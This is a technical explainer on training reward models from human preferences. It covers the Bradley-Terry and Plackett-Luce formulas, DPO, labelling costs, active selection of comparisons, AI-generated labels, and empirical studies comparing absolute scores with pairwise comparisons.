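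$$r(x,y) = \eta^{\top} \phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list for prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $\eta$ holds one weight for each number in the list. The score is the weighted sum. The same network scores the two responses separately, and the loss uses the difference. If only $\eta$ is trained, this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the differences between the two lists. Developers normally train the rest of the network as well.

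The network also solves the problem of having too few comparisons per item, which doesn't arise in chess ratings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public "arena" where people compare chatbots. The arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. A typical RLHF dataset has half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in only one pair.

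One comparison is far too little to estimate a separate score for each response, because the loss would be lowest with every winner infinitely far above its loser. Separate estimates also wouldn't provide scores for responses that nobody had judged, which training the policy requires. Statisticians had the same problem with new sports teams, and by 1973 they were predicting a team's strength from its characteristics. A reward model similarly predicts a response's score from the numbers in $\phi$. When it raises A's score, it also raises the scores of responses with similar numbers, so it can learn a pattern from thousands of single judgements.

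### The loss for absolute scores

When a reward model with this architecture trains on ratings instead, the usual loss is the squared error, $(r(x,y) - s)^2$, where $s$ is the labeller's score. Suppose one labeller rates A at 6 and B at 4, and another says only that A is better. The table shows both losses for four possible outputs of the reward model.

| Model's scores for A and B | Squared error, summed over both | Comparison loss |
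|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3 and 1 | 18 | 0.13 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 9 and 1 | 18 | 0.0003 |

If a labeller scores two responses 6 and 4, squared error heavily penalises a reward model that predicts 3 and 1, even though the order and gap are right. The comparison loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it is the same for both pairs and isn't affected by the labeller's strictness or the responses' absolute quality.

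The comparison loss has no target value for the gap between two responses' rewards. It keeps falling as the preferred response's reward pulls further ahead, and only contrary judgements stop the gap from growing. If labellers pick the longer explanation over the short one in 73% of similar pairs, the total loss is lowest when the gap is about 1. Comparisons therefore give information about the size of a gap only when labellers disagree. If everyone always made the same choice, the labels would determine only the order of the responses, and the distances between them would depend on the network's starting weights and the details of training.

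### Best-of-K choices and rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The chance that a labeller picks response $i$ as the best of $K$ is

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities of coming first are 67%, 24% and 9%. Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to train their reward model on best-of-four choices, with the negative logarithm of the chosen response's probability as the loss.

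The model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The labeller picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is the 67% chance of picking A from all three times the 73% chance of then picking B over C, which is 49%.

InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss on each pair. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because a labeller who ranks A over B and B over C has also ranked A over C. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the training examples too closely, after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

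Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that both approaches converge on the true reward if labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model. With enough data, the full ranking formula gives more precise estimates from the same labels. They also cite research recommending that people rank no more than seven options at once, whereas InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine.

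### What the formula assumes about people

Sun and colleagues offer one justification for the Bradley-Terry formula. They assume that each response has a fixed true reward, which each labeller perceives with a personal bias, and that the labeller picks whichever response seems better. They also assume that, across labellers, the difference between the biases for two responses follows the same logistic curve for every pair.

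Using a single scale limits which patterns of preference the formula can represent. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. The formula also rules out cycles, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Yet a careful labeller might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A because A is too long.

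Using the same curve for every pair assumes that labellers' reliability depends only on the gap in quality between the two responses. Legal memos are harder to compare than jokes, so labellers may disagree more about two memos than about two jokes, even if the difference in quality is just as large. A reward model would then give the memos a smaller gap in reward. The scale of the reward therefore depends on how noisy the labellers' judgments are, and more careful labellers judging the same responses would produce wider gaps. A reward gap of 2 means more agreement than a gap of 1, but not necessarily twice the benefit to a user.

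With three or more options, the Plackett-Luce model also assumes that the odds between any two don't depend on which other options are shown. Suppose labellers split evenly between A and B, and then a near-copy of A is added. The model gives each option a one-third chance, so B's share falls from a half to a third. But labellers who prefer B would probably still pick it, and the two versions of A would divide the other half. Near-copies are a practical concern when labellers choose the best of four responses, because all four may come from the same policy.

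Pooling labels from different people also assumes that they share a scale. Thurstone warned about groups "split in some curious way". In Bradley's example of two judges tasting roast pork, the pooled results ranked one judge's clear favourite last.

There are many theoretical arguments for the Bradley–Terry formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) includes a proof that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of comparisons by an explicit measure of simplicity. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a broader model in which rewards are uncertain. These are good reasons to start with Bradley–Terry, but they aren't evidence that labellers' choices follow it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading it as "a local approximation to a complex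 feedback process".

### Scores without a zero point

Add 10 to the score of every response to the blue sky prompt. The gap between A and B doesn't change, so neither do the predicted choices or the loss. The same holds for any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$\big[r(x,A) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x,B) + f(x)\big] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't show whether a good answer about the sky deserves a higher score than a good poem. A reward model still scores both, but the difference between the scores depends on how the network generalises, and the labels don't constrain it.

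*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty if they differ only by a term $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. This term adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, so it favors none of them.

Developers still set a zero point for the reward before they train the policy, because a large arbitrary offset makes the training signal noisier. Christiano and colleagues normalised rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, and InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero.

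Changing the spread of the scores affects the result, unlike shifting them all by the same amount. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer who reuses a value of $\beta$ with a new reward model has to check that its rewards have the same spread as those of the old one.

### How much data the method needs

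Zhu and colleagues give a guarantee for a simplified case, in which $\phi$ is fixed, training adjusts only the final weights, and labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated weights is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ doesn't depend on either. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit on the error.

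The formula measures the error only in directions that the compared pairs cover. For example, if the two responses in each pair were always the same length, collecting more comparisons would not show how much labellers care about length.

$C$ also grows quickly with the range of the rewards. By the paper's formula, it is about 30 times as large when rewards can range from −5 to 5 as when they can range from −1 to 1. When the gap between two responses' rewards is wide, almost everyone gives the same answer, so the answer provides little information about the size of the gap. Thurstone made a similar point in 1927, when he gave less weight to a win rate of 99% than to one of 55%. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude from their proof that comparisons should be between responses of fairly similar quality.

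A reward model that is accurate on average doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best action, no matter how many comparisons are collected. An action that appears in very few comparisons may, by luck, have an estimated reward that is far too high, and the policy will then choose it.

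Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to be pessimistic. For each policy, their method finds the lowest average reward consistent with the data, then picks the policy for which this figure is highest. The method's shortfall in the four-action case shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This calculation isn't practical for a large neural network, but they see the KL penalty as a rough substitute because it keeps the policy near responses that the comparisons cover. Their result supports the penalty in principle but doesn't establish how large it should be for a real language model, whose reward model learns its own features.

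### Whether Bradley-Terry is necessary

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. They then argue that developers don't need the true reward to pick the best of several responses. The reward model only has to put the responses in the right order, even if the gaps between their scores are wrong.

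This is correct for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the top response. It is less convincing for training with a KL penalty, which weighs each gain in reward against how far the policy moves from the starting model. Widening the reward gap between a good response and an excellent one makes the policy move further from the starting model to produce the excellent one.

Their simpler alternative to Bradley-Terry splits each pair, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won without seeing the other response. The reward is the classifier's output converted to log odds. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two public datasets, with existing reward models standing in for human labellers. For each prompt, the newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the stand-in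 labeller scored that response.

The classifier generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. More than 10% of human labels are probably wrong. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time if they make mistakes independently and equally often.

The simulated labellers made errors at the rates the logistic formula predicts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail. The classifier's advantage must come from how it handles noise in a limited dataset. The reward models were also small and took a language model's features as fixed inputs, so the result may not carry over to the full-sized networks that developers train.

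The team also tried comparing responses to different prompts. Two random responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. Mixing prompts widened the gaps in quality and produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were alike. Such comparisons would also supply the missing zero point, since $f(x)$ no longer cancels. However, a simulated labeller can easily compare two numbers, while a person may have no sensible way to judge whether a poem is better than an explanation of the sky.

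### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry loss can train the policy itself, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the usual goal of a high average reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

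The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ scales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response.

The next step is to solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's. That leaves only the change in each response's probability, so a policy implies a set of rewards.

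A small example with $\beta = 1$ shows this. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.14 |

The last column is the reward column minus $\ln Z$, which is 1.14. The gaps are still exactly 1, so both columns predict the same choices.

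DPO puts these implied rewards into the comparison loss and adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce it:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{chosen}|x)}{\pi_0(\text{chosen}|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{rejected}|x)}{\pi_0(\text{rejected}|x)}\right)$$

Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. As with a reward model, the update is strongest for pairs that the implied rewards rank in the wrong order. A simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

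With $\beta$ at 0.1, an implied gap of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce this shift, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each response has 100 tokens, the shift is equivalent to making each token of the chosen response about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely.

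Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with proximal policy optimisation, and it matched or improved on its response quality in summarisation and dialogue. It also needs much less compute, since the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

DPO keeps all the Bradley-Terry assumptions about labellers, and it can use rankings through the Plackett-Luce model. It doesn't train a separate reward model, which developers could otherwise use to choose among responses after training. In its basic form, DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, usually sampled from the starting model, so the policy gets no feedback on the new kinds of response it produces as it changes.

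## What a learned reward model saves in human labour

How much labour a reward model saves depends on the project and on what one counts. Figures from the main projects range from about a thousandfold reduction to almost no saving for a single training run.

### Labels and trials

Ziegler and colleagues gave each policy two million trials. Assuming a person takes 30 seconds to judge each trial, judging them all would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The team used 5,000 labels for its writing-style tasks and up to 60,000 for summaries, which at the same pace would take about 42 hours and up to 500 hours.

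They also tested how well so few labels can replace a reward on every trial. They first used a classifier of positive reviews in place of human labellers, so the true reward was known. With 20,000 to 60,000 labels from the classifier, a reward model trained the policy nearly as well as the true reward did. With human labellers, 5,000 labels worked as well as 20,000 on the style tasks. More labels did not always help with summaries. Labellers preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 15,000 on 79% of Reddit posts, but preferred it to the one trained with 30,000 on only 40%.

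Christiano and colleagues needed 700 human comparisons for a typical robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the team estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task took between half an hour and five hours of someone's time. For Atari, the team estimated $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, excluding recruitment and supervision, and $25 of computing. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would gain little.

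Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole runs. The team used short clips instead, which let it collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Human comparisons were less useful than error-free ones computed from the game's score. On most Atari games, training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer computed ones.

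The reward model saved much less labour for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, so they read between 132,000 and 297,000 responses. Ouyang and colleagues then trained each policy on 256,000 responses to 31,000 unlabelled prompts. Grading every response for one policy by hand would have taken about as much reading as the ranking did. The saving came from using the same reward model to train policies of three sizes, each in two versions.

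| Training | Responses people read | Responses the reward model scored | Scored per response read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 100 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 240,000 | 2,000,000 | 8 |
| InstructGPT, one policy | 132,000 to 297,000 | 256,000 | 1 to 2 |
| InstructGPT, six policies | 132,000 to 297,000 | 1,536,000 | 5 to 12 |

The table slightly understates the saving from the reward model because it ignores the time people spend reading prompts. A Reddit post in Ziegler's project could be 500 tokens long and a summary only 75, and a labeller read the post once for all four summaries. Measured in tokens, the saving on summaries is about 24-fold.

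A reward model also reduces waiting. InstructGPT's policy trained on batches of 512 responses, so if people had supplied the rewards, training would have paused about 500 times while they scored a batch. The team also used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the supervised model to keep, and to pick the winner when two team members competed to write the best prompt for GPT-3.

### Training with and without a reward model

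None of these projects trained a policy directly on its human labels to see what the reward model added. Kreutzer and colleagues did so in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback*, the follow-up to the failed eBay project. They tried to adapt a German-to-English translation model, trained on general text, to TED talks. The researchers had sixteen students rate 800 translations from 1 to 5, then standardised each student's ratings and averaged them for each translation.

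They measured the results with BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation. BLEU counts how many of a translation's words, and sequences of two to four words, also appear in a human translation of the same text. It marks down translations that are too short, and scores range from 0 to 100.

| Source of the reward | BLEU with human ratings | BLEU with simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
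| The 800 ratings themselves | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| A reward model trained on the ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| A formula that scores every new translation | not possible | 32.5 |

Training directly on the ratings could only make those 800 translations more or less likely. With a reward model, the policy could produce five new translations for each sentence and get a score for every one. This increased the gain from 0.5 points to 1.1.

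This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the two routes used different training algorithms and the reward model also trained on 90,000 translations of other texts, which a formula had scored against human translations. Without those 90,000 examples, it would have overfitted to the 800 ratings. Some of the extra gain may come from the added data.

In the simulation in the last row, scoring every new translation with a formula raised BLEU by 5.5 points. The reward model raised it by 1.2 points, about a fifth as much. The formula has an advantage because it is closely related to BLEU, but a reward model trained on 800 judgements was clearly a weak substitute for unlimited feedback.

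In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a larger test at Google DeepMind, using a language model with nine billion parameters. They collected comparisons of the policy's latest responses and trained the policy on them with and without a reward model. The versions without a reward model did somewhat better than ordinary RLHF on old responses, but worse than the version with one.

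Their training procedure suggests why. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses and the labeller compared two. The reward model then scored all 16, so the policy could also learn from the best and worst of them. The policy then trained on another 64 prompts for which there was no feedback. The labeller was itself a large reward model trained on real human choices, so the result still needs testing with human labellers.

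### Ranking several responses at once

A labeller who ranks nine responses reads each of them once, whereas judging the 36 possible pairs separately would mean reading 72 responses.

The 36 answers overlap, though, since some follow from others. The overlap can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Nine responses can be in 9! = 362,880 different orders, and

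$$\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$$

so a full ranking holds at most about 18.5 bits. Thirty-six independent comparisons could hold 36.

| Task | Responses read | Pairs | Most information (bits) | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best-of-four choice | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

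Ranking nine responses gives about four times as much information per response read as a single comparison does. Both amounts are upper limits, because labellers make mistakes, and neither accounts for the effort of sorting. Putting nine responses in order, two at a time, can take 19 comparisons or more, which the labeller has to make even if only the final ranking is recorded.

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs because the pairs overlapped. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the data could train the model on it eight times.

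Keeping each prompt's pairs together and averaging the loss over them made the reward model much more accurate on new comparisons. Training also took less compute, because the network processed each response in a ranking of nine once instead of eight times. Averaging also keeps a ranking of nine responses (36 pairs) from counting six times as much as a ranking of four (six pairs).

Dataset sizes quoted in pairs can therefore overstate how many separate judgements people made. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings, for example, contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

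### Fresh labels and quality control

Some of the labour recurs as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues compared offline collection, in which people label only the starting model's responses, with online collection, in which labelling continues while the policy trains. In the online version, they collected labels fastest at the start, retrained the reward model 19 times, and paused the policy whenever the labellers fell behind.

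Each version used 60,000 labels for summaries. Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries about 65% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts. Online collection didn't help with the style tasks, which needed few labels and presumably didn't push the policy as far from its starting point.

Online collection caused problems beyond the labelling work. It tied labelling, reward-model training and policy training into one system, so a bug in any part stopped everything. The team eventually recommended collecting labels in batches, which Stiennon and colleagues then did.

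Published label counts also leave out some of the work. Ziegler and colleagues counted only the labels they used, not the answers to test questions or the work of freelancers who failed those questions. They say this uncounted work can easily exceed the useful labels in a short project, though it was modest in their longer ones. They also sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each to measure agreement, which meant they needed 20% more answers.

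Ouyang and colleagues saved money by having only one contractor judge most comparisons. They acknowledge that repeated labels could have shown where contractors disagreed. With only one label, researchers can't tell a careless click from a minority view.

### Choosing which comparisons to buy

Another way to save labour is to ask people to compare only the pairs that will improve the reward model. Christiano's team tried a version of this in 2017, but it made performance worse on some tasks. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of pairs as a problem of experimental design, where the aim is to learn as much as possible about the reward from a limited number of questions.

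Recent results look much better. Asghari and colleagues collected labels online and used a reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that extrapolates well beyond their data.

The tenfold saving comes from the whole method, which also includes a small change to the training signal that stops the policy from collapsing partway through. The simulated labeller helped too, because it answered at once and chose between responses with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The algorithm learns after every 64 comparisons, so a project with 20,000 human labels would have to wait for people about 300 times, which would bring back the difficulties that Ziegler's team had with online collection.

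*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested the effect of pair selection alone, using a very small language model and another model as the labeller. The method estimates uncertainty in the last layer of the reward model and uses it to pick a strong response and a rival to compare it with. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly, against 56.1% when the pairs were random. After 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%.

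The second pair of figures comes from a single run, and accuracy with random pairs fell as the data more than doubled, so much of the gap could be noise. The authors also picked the best of five settings after seeing the results. At 3,500 comparisons, the best setting ignored uncertainty when choosing the rival and favoured strong responses instead.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also moved away from pairs of similar quality. Two of their methods select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and they report equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a selection method with a theoretical guarantee on how many labels it needs, which depends on the problem.

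Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the best reason for doubt in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online direct preference optimisation, and changed only how they picked the pairs for AI judges to label. They compared random choice with a method that selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain, and then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. The selection method barely improved how often the judges preferred the trained policy, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

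Selection did help the weakest model on one task, where some of the runs trained on randomly chosen pairs collapsed and lost much of their general ability. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and no very large models. They used fresh responses from the current policy both with and without selection, and they suspect that such responses are already informative enough. If so, much of the saving in Asghari's experiment may come from collecting labels online, and less from choosing the pairs.

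A method for choosing what to label has to save more on labour than it adds in computing costs. At Christiano's costs of $36 for labour and $25 for computing, halving the labels would save $18, while a twentyfold increase in computing would add $475. Careful selection makes more sense when a doctor or a lawyer has to provide each label.

### Labels from another model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a large model the instructions, a text and two summaries, asked it to explain which summary was better, and then recorded the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2". They ran every comparison twice, with the summaries in reverse order the second time, because the model tended to favour a summary based on its position. They then trained a reward model on the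 averaged probabilities.

Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 71% of the time, and preferred those of a policy trained on human labels to the supervised model's 73% of the time. When they compared the two policies directly, they split evenly. Results for helpful dialogue were similar. On a test of harmlessness, they judged 88% of the AI-trained policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

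Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, using list prices from 2023. 60,000 labels would then cost about $3,600 from a model and $40,000 from people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the labellers and setting up either system, and expert labellers would cost more.

The AI labels reflected people's choices less accurately than human labels did. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted 74.2% of new human choices between summaries, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue, at 67.8% compared with 76.0%. Surprisingly, evaluators liked the resulting policies no less. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement.

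An AI judge also weakens the original case for a reward model, since it can score every trial itself. Lee and colleagues had a small language model rate each response from 1 to 10 while the policy trained. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time. They preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small model's comparisons. Using absolute scores instead of comparisons may not explain this second result, because the direct ratings also stayed up to date as the policy changed. People still had to judge the results, and three of them ranked the responses in each of about 2,000 test cases.

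## Studies that tested scores against comparisons

A developer who chooses between scores and comparisons decides both what to ask the judges and which loss to use when training the reward model. These decisions usually go together, but they don't have to, because a developer can turn two scores into a comparison. Some researchers have varied only the loss and others have also varied the question, which is one reason their results conflict.

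### Exact scores from a formula

Christiano and colleagues tested both kinds of label on their robot and Atari tasks, using a program that knew the true reward to label the clips. In some runs, the program picked whichever of two clips had earned more reward. In others, it gave each clip's exact total, and the reward model was trained to predict that number using squared error. The totals contained strictly more information, since they showed how much better one clip was as well as which one was better. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, where results were averaged over five runs with 700 labels each.

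The team's explanation was that the rewards varied a lot in scale. Suppose a clumsy robot's clips earn between 0 and 2 points, and a skilled robot's clips earn about 100. A reward model that predicts 90 for a clip worth 100 adds 100 to the squared error. Swapping the scores of two clips worth 0 and 2 adds only 8, although this mistake would teach a clumsy robot to prefer the worse behavior. Training therefore mostly improves the predictions of large rewards. A comparison records only which clip won, so two clips of a clumsy robot can affect training as much as two clips of a skilled one, and the reward model can use whatever spread of scores is easiest to learn.

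On Atari, the team clipped the rewards, so the reward model in effect had to predict only their sign, which removed the problem of scale. The two methods performed quite differently from game to game, but neither was consistently better. Clipping wouldn't have worked for the robots, because the relative sizes of their rewards matter.

A person using a 1-to-7 scale can't give one clip a hundred times the score of another, so this problem is much smaller for human ratings. The robot result is a good reason to be careful with squared error when rewards vary widely in size, but it gives little reason to avoid human ratings.

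### One set of ratings, two losses

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, also varied the loss, but with real human judgements. They used another team's ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Each summary's score was the average of five crowd workers' ratings of −1, 0 or 1. They trained one version of the reward model to predict this score using squared error, and another using the Bradley-Terry loss on all ten pairs of summaries for each article, with the higher-rated summary as the winner.

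The team tried six designs of reward model and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each one's scores for new summaries followed the workers' order. The correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Training on pairs gave a higher correlation for all six designs, by between 0.007 and 0.059. For the best design, which used the language model BERT to read the text, it rose from 0.487 to 0.505.

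According to the team, the pairwise loss did better because it pushes the reward model directly towards the right order. The test also suited this loss, because a rank correlation measures only order. On Pearson's correlation, which reflects the sizes of the differences, squared error did better with two of the six designs.

Workers in this experiment rated summaries and were never asked to compare two, so it only shows how to use ratings already collected. These ratings were also unusually easy to turn into pairs. An average of five ratings on a three-point scale can take eleven values, so many pairs that a single worker would have scored equally still had a winner. Böhm and colleagues then trained their summarisers only with the reward model trained on pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other reward model would have produced worse summaries.

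### Students scoring and comparing translations

Kreutzer and colleagues also varied the question. Sixteen students scored 800 translations from TED talks, while a separate group of 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with the option of "no preference". The team chose pairs that were similar in length but differed in quality according to an automatic measure. Both groups judged a quarter of their items twice so that the team could check whether each person's judgments were consistent.

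They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two judgements of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two judgements in the whole set. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that judgements of the same item are no closer than judgements picked at random.

For scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. Suppose one student gives three translations 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter student gives them 3, 2 and 1. The students differ by 2 on every translation, so $D_o$ is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 0, even though the students agree completely about the order of the translations and the gaps between them. Standardising each student's scores turns both sets into 1, 0 and −1, and alpha rises to 1.

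The students' raw scores had an alpha of 0.23. The table shows what happened once the team had standardised them.

| Measure | Standardised scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students (alpha) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Students' agreement with themselves (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent students | 0.51 (8 students) | 0.39 (5 students) |
| Agreement between students without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
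| Rank correlation of learned reward with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The students disagreed a great deal whichever question they answered. Standardising the scores improved them significantly, but the difference between standardised scores and comparisons was not significant.

The second row comes closest to testing the reason Christiano's team gave for using comparisons, that people make them more consistently. The students who compared agreed with themselves more than those who scored, by 0.11, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). With so few students, it would have had to be about 0.15 to be significant, so the result is compatible with either a useful advantage for comparisons or none. The students who compared rated their task slightly easier, at 5.7 on average against 4.8 for scoring, on a scale where 10 was very easy.

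The effects of the two filters suggest that scoring and comparing fail in different ways. Removing inconsistent students helped the scores more, while removing disputed items helped the comparisons more. This fits the students' own accounts, in which those who scored reported trouble weighing one kind of error against another, and those who compared reported trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

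The two kinds of feedback differed most clearly in how well a reward model learned from them. The team tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations, and the model trained on scores better predicted how much editing was needed to turn each one into a human translation. It also led to a better translation system, which reached 28.1 BLEU, compared with 27.8 for the system that used the reward model trained on comparisons.

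Human inconsistency can't explain this, because the gap was at least as wide (0.26 against 0.13) when a formula replaced the students. The design may have put comparisons at a disadvantage in two ways. There were 800 scored translations to learn from but only 400 pairs. The test also ranked translations of different sentences against each other, while the students only compared translations of the same sentence, which set no common zero point across sentences.

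### Scores and comparisons that disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether people prefer the same responses when they score them as when they compare them. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca, a small language model. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 13 workers scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them in pairs and could answer that the two were equal. Four workers judged each item. The team then turned the scores into comparisons and checked them against the comparisons workers had made directly.

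The two disagreed for 59.4% of the pairs. When GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both ways, its scores and comparisons disagreed for 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.)

In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. This happened for 45.0% of the human pairs, while the two formats gave opposite winners for only 14.2%. The level of agreement therefore depends heavily on how one counts ties. The table shows this, calculated from the team's published breakdown, along with the agreement one would expect if the scores and comparisons were unrelated.

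| Rule for ties | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A tie agrees only with another tie | 40.6% | 33% |
| A tie against a winner counts as half an agreement | 63.1% | 56% |
| Leave out every pair with a tie in either format | 65.8% | 50% |

Agreement is only modestly better than chance under all three rules. But the workers also agreed poorly with one another when they all made comparisons. The team checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement, and got 62.7%, almost the same as the 63.1% between formats.

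Much of the apparent conflict between scores and comparisons may therefore be ordinary disagreement about responses of similar quality. Different workers did the two tasks, so the human data can't fully separate the effect of the format from differences between workers. The format probably had some effect, though. The scores and comparisons in the table each combine three workers' judgements, so they should have agreed with each other more than one worker agrees with three.

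GPT-3.5 did both tasks, so its results aren't affected by differences between annotators. But its ties are hard to compare because they had different causes in the two formats. Two responses tied on scores if they got the same number, which happened often because GPT-3.5 gave mostly 5s and 6s. In comparisons, the team recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses, which is a sign of bias towards one position. In a smaller test, GPT-4's scores and comparisons disagreed for 50% of pairs.

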